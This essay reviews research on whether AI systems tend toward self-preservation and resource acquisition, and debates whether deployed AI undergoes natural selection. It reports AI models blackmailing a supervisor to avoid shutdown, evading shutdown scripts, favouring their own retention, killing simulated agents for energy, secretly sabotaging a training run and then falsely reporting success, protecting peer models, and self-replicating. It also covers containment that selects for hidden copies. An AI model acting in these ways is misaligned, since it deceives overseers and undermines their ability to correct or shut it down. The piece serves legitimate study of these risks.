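In a well-known test, Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, had access to a fictional company's emails. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes what the model could infer from them: a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that the model was continuing a story. The prompt was full of hints that pointed towards blackmail, and colleagues in the emails wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were facing execution. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who holds that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. If selection had produced the deception, deceptive systems would have had to outcompete honest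 ones over many generations, as Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an earlier version of this reading. Microsoft's Bing Chat had reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Most characters who say "I" in the training text are humans with bodies to protect, so a model that continues a human-like conversation will often play someone who fears death. It is less clear whether such a character would try to save the hardware, the program running on it, or a single conversation. That would depend on what the character took itself to be, whereas a planner would protect whatever its goal required.

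Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea further in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. In one demonstration, they began Claude Opus 4's answer with a remark about hiding a secret goal and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded an interest in paperclips.

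Marks and colleagues also use the idea to explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Training a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to take over the world in unrelated conversations. The same training does not have this effect if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. A habit of writing insecure code should form in both cases, because the code is the same. A change of character explains the difference better, since slipping flaws into a customer's software suggests malice and supplying them on request does not.

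Even if the role-play reading is right, an imitated drive can do harm. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* points out that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort in knowing that the agent was only playing a part. Boudry agrees, and would not give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

A model can also plan while playing a role. A novelist can write a character who plans a robbery, and a model that plays such a character with access to real tools may work out the steps and carry them out. Imitation explains where a goal came from, while planning and habit are ways of acting on it. Imitation still makes a distinct prediction that behaviour should change when the wording alters the character, even if the options and their results stay the same.

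### Shutdown tests with clearer instructions

Thorstad describes the most extensive test of whether models resist being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered more problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

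Almost any explanation fits this result. A planner whose goal was to finish the problems would avoid the shutdown, and so would an agent with a drive to survive. Training on difficult coding tasks could have left a habit of working around obstacles. A model could also have been imitating a conscientious employee or a rogue AI.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a rerun from 2025 that separates some of these possibilities. The researchers counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. They ran each version 1,000 times:

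| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions say in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions also put the shutdown before everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers ran the last three versions with o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and both always complied. The last version is the most informative because the models had already finished the maths. An agent with a drive to survive would still have resisted, and a habit of evading shutdown messages should have appeared there too. A planned subgoal would have ended with the task, as it did for LeCun's coffee robot.

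Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. A commenter objected that this misses the point, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts, even if it gives more weight to a clear order. Another commenter replied that the results show at most that the model has a reason to stay on during one particular task, not a general tendency to preserve itself. These positions are largely compatible. The rerun is consistent with a planned subgoal that instructions can override, and it gives no sign that the model has a general drive to preserve itself.

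The behavior would also fit imitation of a conscientious employee, or a misunderstanding in which the model treated getting around the shutdown as the task it had been given. Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of the episodes in which Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the smaller number in which it failed to comply after an advance warning.

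Instructions were less effective in the Palisade tests. Telling models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad notes that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and that no model in the tests was doing anything harmful that a shutdown would have stopped.

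### One decision in two roles

A system that stays in use keeps whatever influence it has. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for keeping themselves in use. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gave benchmark scores for an existing AI system and a possible replacement that was slightly better on average. Each model decided twice whether to replace the existing system, once in the role of that system and once in the role of the replacement. The study measured how often a model favoured its own role both times, although the scores were the same.

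A planner that wanted only what was best for the company would give the same advice in both roles, as would a model with a habit of recommending either upgrades or caution. A planner with aims of its own would reverse its advice to favour itself in each role, because being in use would help it achieve those aims. A model that imitated people would do the same, since people usually argue for keeping the job they have or getting the one they have applied for.

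Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their advice in this way more than 40 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3 percent of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5 percent. Random answers would produce this reversal 25 percent of the time, but they would produce the opposite reversal equally often, and it was very rare. When asked to judge as outsiders, models also tended to keep the existing system if the improvement was small, so some of the caution was reasonable. However, the models with the most reversals resisted replacement far more in the role of the existing system than they did as outsiders.

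Extra reasoning lowered the rate, which counts against a plan. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at its highest, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 85.6 to 41.6 percent when it was allowed to reason. A planner that reasons for longer should see more clearly what it would lose by being replaced, so its rate should rise. This looks more like a model that argues its character's side until it reasons enough to compare the numbers.

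But a planner might also hide its preference. When the prompt said the scenario was an evaluation, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B reversed its advice in 19.7 percent of scenarios, down from 33.2 percent. The rate for the version without extended reasoning hardly changed. Models that reason may be better at recognising what a test is for.

The rates also depended on the relationship between the two systems. When the replacement was a fine-tuned version of the existing model, the rates for the two versions of Qwen3-30B fell by about 9 and 17 percentage points. When the prompt mentioned a competitor, both rose by about 5 points. A planner might expect a model fine-tuned from it to share its goals, so this pattern fits both planning and imitation of human loyalties. When the existing system was a known security risk, the rate fell in three of six models and stayed about the same or rose in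 the other three.

A model can have a low rate without having good judgement. In a further test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced at least half the time for every challenger, including weaker models, so it may have learned to defer rather than weigh the evidence.

### Prompts for and against

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, covers a wider range of conduct. Its 76 scenarios give models opportunities to avoid shutdown, gain unauthorized access, copy themselves, evade monitoring or deceive people. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used it to measure how much a short addition to the prompt could change what a model proposed. One addition put the objective first and encouraged the model to keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown, self-copying and the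 use of credentials. Another AI model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed such conduct.

| Qwen3 model | Encouraging prompt | Forbidding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained only to predict text | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, trained for extended reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, trained only to predict text | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
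| 30B, trained for extended reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

These tendencies clearly changed with the prompt, which a fixed habit would not do. Planning and imitation are harder to tell apart, because the encouraging prompt nearly asks for the behaviour. A planner might comply because the prompt stressed the objective, while an imitator might comply because it called for a ruthless character. The models were also never tested without either addition to the prompt, so the results do not show what they would have proposed by default.

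The models trained only to predict text are the most useful for identifying the source of power-seeking, because they had received no instruction training or reinforcement learning. They proposed power-seeking conduct in 60 to 66 percent of their usable answers to the encouraging prompt, and habits formed by reward cannot explain this. Training for extended reasoning raised the rate in the smaller model and lowered it in the larger one. The gap between 2.8 and 4.2 percent in the table is about one scenario, so differences this small mean little.

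### Sharing and killing for energy

In these tests, the models mostly wrote about what they would do. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, instead let models act in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents that compete for resources. Agents lived on a grid where taking a step used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1 and a food source supplied 50. They could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it included a warning that agents would die if their energy fell below zero.

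In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. After the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent.

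Killing a neighbour for its 20 units would let an agent stand still for about 20 more steps. A planner that wanted its agent to last as long as possible would attack with or without the extra sentence, which did not change how much energy any action used. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the fall in GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, presumably because the threat no longer seemed real. But the original prompt already described a world of grid squares and energy units, so it seems more likely that the model was imitating a character and the sentence changed which kind. Even so, one would not have expected role-play to reduce attacks, since players in games often kill more readily than people do in life.

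There were also very few trials. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one.

Agents with plenty of energy provide better evidence about acquisitiveness. In a larger simulation, agents could not reproduce once the population reached 60, so extra energy had little use except as a reserve. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in areas rich in food and largely stopped moving, as a planner with enough energy would. GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This could be a habit or a drive, but maps of where the agents went do not show whether they were still collecting energy they had little use for.

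In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the route led through lethal poison, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100 to 33.3 percent. They conclude that survival took priority over the task. But the models that always complied advanced only 6.7 squares on average, about half as far as they usually got on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to avoid the poison.

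Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned to act as if they were trying to survive because human writing is full of reasoning about survival. That is plausible, but testing it requires changing the training data, and they compared models that were already trained and differed in many ways.

### Changing the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with writing about AI. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed mainly in how much it contained about AI systems and how those systems behaved. They asked each model two sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which would help an AI system gain resources, avoid shutdown or otherwise advance its own aims. The table shows how often each model chose that answer before any training as an assistant. The researchers had generated stories about situations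 like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories made up only about 1 percent of the training text. None of the models had yet been trained with reward, so habits formed by reward cannot explain the differences. There is also no obvious reason why training on stories about well-behaved AI would make a model less able to work out that resources are useful. The models had apparently learned from their training text how an AI character is likely to behave.

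The evidence that examples affect behaviour is stronger for good examples than for bad ones. A model answering at random would choose the self-serving answer 50 percent of the time, so the scores of 9 and 6 percent with good examples are far below chance. A model that chose the self-serving answer 51 percent of the time was not clearly seeking anything, and the extra stories of bad behaviour made no difference on the second set.

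Part of the effect survived further training. After all four models had received the same assistant training, and with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model originally trained on ordinary text still chose the self-serving answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on more text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct a behaviour that a model represents clearly.

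The experiment does not show how much acquisitiveness models learn from writing about people, because removing documents about AI leaves novels about misers and advice on building a fortune in the training text. A direct test would have to vary how often people in the training text gather more than they need, while keeping enough text about money for the model to learn what money is used for.

### Newer models

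By 2026 researchers were testing more capable agents in longer simulations, though the published cases often concern sabotage rather than resources. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional project to remove certain features from an AI model. Messages in the simulation showed that Gemini had objected to the work and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight more. In one of the secret cases, it replaced a file so that the training run would change nothing, then reported success. Among eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of its 20 runs.

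Interfering could not have helped Gemini complete the assigned work. Gemini did plan in that run, writing in its reasoning that the team would restart a cancelled job and that a subtle change might go unnoticed. But the scenario had supplied the motive by giving Gemini a history of objections. Gemini may therefore have adopted its goal by imitation and then planned how to achieve it. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not clearly explain its conduct. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

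Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way people protect loved ones, or even strangers. A planner pursuing only its own task would usually have no reason to protect other models. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. This case also raises the question of whether the model's conduct served its assigned task.

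These newer cases show that capable models sometimes act against instructions for reasons other than their own survival. They provide little evidence about whether the models would accumulate money or computing power beyond what a task needed. ROME's mining remains more direct evidence on that question.

### Telling the three sources apart

Suppose a model has to clean up a set of data and can claim spare computing credits that nobody has assigned to it. An experimenter could vary what the credits are good for, how the prompt describes the situation and how the model was trained:

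| Change | If claiming is a plan | If it is a habit formed by reward | If it is imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credits cannot help with the task, and the model knows this | It stops | It continues for a time | It continues if the character would |
| The same rules and credits appear in a different kind of story | Little changes | Little changes if the cue remains | It changes with the character |
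| The training text contains fewer acquisitive characters | Little changes if the model still understands the credits | Little changes if later rewards are the same | It becomes rarer |
| The experimenter tests the model before reinforcement learning | It appears if the model can already plan well enough | It is absent | It is already present |

Raising the stakes would also help distinguish planning, habit and imitation. If failing the task had worse consequences and extra credits made success more likely, a planner should claim more of them. A model acting from habit should change its behavior little, while an imitator should respond as its character would. The experimenter would also have to vary whether the model believed anyone was watching, as in the example of the spare parts and the inspector.

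Some models would probably combine imitation and planning. For example, a model might claim credits only when playing an ambitious founder, and only while they were useful. It would have learned the ambition from its training text, but it would be planning how to satisfy it. Changing the prompt might be enough to stop this behavior, unless later training had made the founder the model's usual character.

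## Whether deployed AI systems undergo natural selection

After a model is deployed, people keep deciding whether to copy, adapt or drop it, and their decisions change which AI systems exist. A model that plays an ambitious founder, for example, will spread if customers like the results and disappear if they don't. Hendrycks thinks that this process is natural selection and that it will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich disagree. Two biologists and an AI researcher, writing in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026, took a position closer to Hendrycks's.

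### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues from two premises, that selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that selection usually favours selfish behaviour. He supports the first by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. First, AI systems vary because their users want different things. Armies and companies will adapt AI for different purposes, and a less scrupulous firm may tell its agent to avoid getting caught breaking the law rather than to obey it. Second, traits pass from one system to the next because developers modify existing models, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals. Third, people adopt some systems more than others.

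Natural selection does not require anything like reproduction, as long as versions resemble one another. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome, so much of Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product.

Selection can favor acquisitive agents. An agent with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, which gives the owner a reason to keep it and other people a reason to copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off will tend to outlast others, and an agent that will break rules when nobody notices has more options than one that never breaks them. Hendrycks expects these advantages to build up fast, because many generations of AI could eventually fit into a few minutes. Selection would have little to act on if one trustworthy laboratory supplied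 nearly all the world's advanced AI, but he considers that highly improbable.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. This definition is very broad. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter might be selfish too. Selection could therefore favour selfish AI in his sense without favouring acquisitive AI.

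### What breeders can breed

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but think this tells us little. They use a scheme by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who rates populations on several scales instead of asking only whether they evolve by natural selection. The scales include how faithful the copying is, whether small changes in design make small differences to fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Bacteria are close to the standard case, while empires are marginal because they grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce. AI development also looks marginal in some respects, since companies borrow features from one another, which makes lines of descent hard to separate, and engineers often replace a whole design at once.

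Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the selection process. In breeder selection, also called domestication, people decide which variants to copy. People who wanted gentle dogs killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, and people who wanted fighting dogs did the opposite. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we cannot use them to predict which kind of dog will result.

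Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the minimal one to show that AI systems undergo selection, then predicts selfishness from the example of wild animals, which undergo blind selection. In an appendix he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory, but a prediction about temperament depends on who does the selecting. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's inference, but it does not show that AI systems will be docile, and Boudry and Friederich don't say that it does. For example, an army that bred AI systems for lethality would still have domesticated them, in the sense that people would control their copying.

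Commercial competition doesn't have to favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and its makers understand less about how it works. They compare today's developers to plant breeders before genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

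Customers may not notice every trait that helps an AI system persist. Suppose 200 firms use one of two equally good assistants, 100 firms each. One is easy to remove. The other connects to so many of a firm's systems that removing it is a major project. Each year, half the firms using each assistant want a change. All of those with the first assistant remove it, but only a fifth of those with the second do. The firms that remove their assistant then pick between the two at random. After a year, 120 firms have the assistant that is hard to remove, and in the long run about 167 do. It spreads even though people make every decision and none of them prefers an assistant that is hard to remove.

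This example falls between breeding and blind selection. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people favour certain animals without trying to change the breed. People who control copying control a trait only if they can see that trait and consider it when choosing what to copy.

A system might also work out what its selectors want and hide its motives from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes what selection was supposed to explain. This reply succeeds against an argument that relies on selection alone, but a system could acquire a hidden aim in other ways. For example, Mallen and Shlegeris describe schemers, systems whose long-term goals lead them to earn reward in training. If people then copied the systems that looked docile, they would spread schemers along with systems that really were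 docile.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The PNAS exchange began in April 2026 with a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on what they call evolvable AI. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. An ecosystem scenario is close to what Boudry and Friederich call going feral, after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Tierra was a small, contained ecosystem. Ray built its memory and its reaper, but he didn't choose which programs survived. Müller and colleagues hold that selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

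Boudry agrees that blind selection of this kind would be dangerous, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, but he disputes how near such selection is. He answered the paper first in an essay and then in a shorter commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July with a reply.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that improves its own code, keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. Since the agents themselves write code, a better agent can also be better at making further improvements. Müller and colleagues think that such methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tasks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have descendants. He is right that this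 is breeding, but it shares a weakness with training, because an agent that exploits a mistake in the tests may leave more descendants than one that does the work properly.

### Thousands of selectors

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues conclude that describing this process as husbandry wrongly assumes central control. Users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread, and they may undo what the original developer did. A company might select for docility, then a platform for holding people's attention and a criminal for getting past filters.

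Boudry answers that most domestication was also uncoordinated, with thousands of people producing medieval crops and dog breeds without a common programme. He adds that AI systems should be less likely to all become selfish if the people selecting them have different tastes, just as dog breeders took their animals in many directions. If a company breeds an AI system to be addictive, he attributes the harm to the company's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes.

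Each of these selectors has foresight, so the process isn't blind as Tierra was. But customers with different goals could still select for the same means, much as in instrumental convergence. A lawyer, a shopkeeper and a fraudster want different things from an agent, yet all three may prefer one that finishes the job without asking for help. If agents with access to more accounts and more computing power finish more jobs, all three will favour those agents. How strong this tendency is in real markets is an empirical question. It would weaken if customers could see what access an agent had and objected to it.

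### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made the animal or plant harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the April paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and Müller and colleagues argue that this closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge.

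Boudry's counterexample is again the chess engine, which programmers have made stronger for decades without making it harder to control. But a chess engine knows only the board, so it is a poor test of systems that can understand and deceive people. He also writes that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out planning and whatever a model learns from reward or human writing. Still, he is right that intelligence is a capacity, not a motive. Selecting for intelligence makes an acquisitive system more dangerous, whatever made it acquisitive, and may also help a planner see more uses for resources.

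In the July exchange, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the system is then used for a million tasks a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that developers will probably have to rely on outward behaviour and that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia.

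They also disagree about deception. Boudry says that a moth with misleading wing patterns deceives birds because the trick's success affects how common the moth's genes become. He thinks a deployed language model is different because its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. Laboratories can retrain only the models they catch, so a model that deceives them successfully keeps its traits, and its success affects what people copy.

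### Controls that select for escape

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI system to have the same effect, favouring whatever gets around it.

Suppose that a million copies of a feral program are running and that ten carry a change that helps them hide. In each round, a clean-up tool deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones. Every survivor then makes two more copies of itself. After three rounds only about 60 copies remain, but more than half of them are hidden. The number of hidden copies grows by half in every round, so after another 26 rounds there are over a million copies again.

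According to HUN-REN's account, human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be absolute and complete. Slightly less control can be enough. If the tool deleted 70 percent of the hidden copies, each would leave 0.9 copies on average and both types would die out, though the hidden type would become relatively more common as they did. Similarly, smallpox disappeared although vaccinators never reached everyone. Defenders need a method that keeps every variant from replacing itself, including variants that have not yet appeared, and this is hard when there are many variants.

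Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. He expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks well-behaved AI systems would help track down feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He mentions humans as an exception, since they wiped out many large animals in the late Pleistocene, but he considers this a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and animals that had no equally intelligent allies. His forecast therefore depends on the defenders' AI keeping pace with feral AI.

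A history of human control would offer some protection at first. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, explains that domestication can make an organism less able to thrive in the wild. It also stresses that domesticated species have still gone feral, sometimes to people's great frustration.

### Harm without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao (2026) deny that selfishness is the danger. Much in biology is at least consistent with their position. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat both. The rabies virus manipulates mammals, although it has no mind. Neither wishes to dominate, and what each does to its host depends on how it spreads.

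A replicator could also do harm by being numerous. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would eventually divert some that people need. The population would keep taking more even if no copy was acquisitive and each used only the computing power and electricity required to make the next one. Testing a single copy for greed would therefore not reveal the problem.

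### How much selection can accumulate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, was sceptical of loose claims that machines evolve. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he argued that meeting the minimal conditions for selection achieves little, because building complex traits also requires faithful copying, many rounds of selection and large differences in fitness. Corporations compete and some go bankrupt, but a new company only loosely resembles the one it came from, so any gains from selection in one generation are soon lost.

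If selection adds one point to a trait in every round, and copying then loses half of everything gained so far, the inherited gain is 0.5 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never exceeds 1. If copying loses only 1 percent, the gain can approach 99 points, though reaching half of that takes 69 rounds. Organisms copy their DNA far more accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate for plant and animal cells of no more than about one in ten billion per base pair (one "letter" of DNA) in each generation.

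The number of rounds matters just as much. In the earlier example of two types growing at 3 and 2 percent, the acquisitive type needed about 471 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to half. That would take almost 118 years at four generations a year, or about 15 months at one a day. But if people copied one variant twice as often as the other, it would pass half in seven rounds, starting from the same 1 percent. Software users do sometimes abandon one product for another in large numbers, so a few rounds of selection could change which existing systems are common. A few rounds could not build a complex new drive from small random changes, as evolution did in animals.

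### Weights, prompts, templates and firms

How far Yudkowsky's doubts apply to AI depends on what people are copying.

Copies of a model's weights are normally exact, so variation has to come from further training or from merging models. In April, Müller and colleagues proposed treating these modified versions as genetic material. A handful of companies decide which closed models to keep, and a new generation takes months, while thousands of people choose among open-weight models, and small modifications can take hours. Because copying is exact and major generations are few, selection is better suited to spreading an existing trait than to gradually building a new one.

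Prompts change much faster. People copy or reword them, and developers run automated searches in which a program generates variants and keeps those that score best. A generation in these searches may last seconds. But a prompt's effect depends on the model that reads it, so a prompt refined over thousands of rounds may lose its advantage when the model changes. A prompt that encouraged an agent to claim spare computing power would spread if it raised the score and nobody charged for the computing power.

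An agent template packages a prompt with tools, stored memories and permissions so that other people can set up the same agent. Of the four, templates seem the most likely to carry acquisitiveness. Someone who copies a template because it gets results will usually copy its permissions too, including any the agent doesn't need. Templates are also easy to recombine, and many people choose them, often without paying much attention. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe recent work in which an agent revised its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They want developers of high-impact agents to record what each prompt, memory, tool and merged model was derived from, which would at least show where an unwanted trait came from.

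Firms copy one another's practices badly. A company that imitates a successful rival's use of AI can see the products and perhaps the software, but has to guess at the rest. Customers, investors, regulators and courts decide which firms survive, over years or decades. All this supports Yudkowsky's claim about corporations. But firms can drive selection among AI systems without evolving much themselves. If firms that delegate more to agents take business from firms that delegate less, the agents suited to wide delegation will spread with them, even though each firm's internal culture is hard to copy.

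### AI systems that copy themselves

In all these cases, people or programs they set up do the copying. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They are concerned that such abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible and that models are improving quickly, but they do not attribute these abilities to evolution.

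The ability to copy itself is not enough for an AI system to give rise to an evolving population. The copies would also have to keep running, find enough computing power to make more copies, and have inherited differences that affected how many they made. Neither side in the exchange claims that such a self-sustaining population exists. Rana and Singh suggest checking AI systems for five properties: the ability to start new instances of themselves, traits that persist from one instance to the next, a source of variation, some pressure that favours certain variants, and access to outside resources such as rented servers. They think regulators should ask whether a system could become a lineage, as well as how capable it is.

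A lineage of language-model agents could acquire useful functions without relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* recounts a suggestion from the April paper that a model could predict which functions it needed to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Bacteria similarly take up resistance genes from other lineages, but without predicting which ones they need.

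Boudry and Friederich think that self-improvement of this sort would no longer be blind selection, because the AI systems would be planning their own descendants. That would be true of a system with no rivals. If many systems were competing, each could plan its own descendants without controlling which lineages grew. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers this kind of evolution, in which the traits of AI systems depend on how well earlier systems designed and propagated their successors. A system that designed modest successors, even for excellent reasons, could leave fewer of them than a competitor that designed acquisitive ones.

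## What competition among AI systems selects for

When people copy the most successful AI agents, acquisitive agents will spread only if acquisitiveness helps them succeed. Hendrycks expects it usually will. But gathering resources also has drawbacks, which can make acquisitive types decline, so even if selection acts on deployed AI systems, it may not favour acquisitiveness.

### A market in arithmetic

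Arguments about how AI systems will evolve have mostly been abstract. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides a concrete case by simulating a market of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

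Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and output was free. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. A neutral version had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times.

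| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Output costs money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents could not have planned any of this. They had no information about the payment rule, how well they had done, or the possibility of bankruptcy, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

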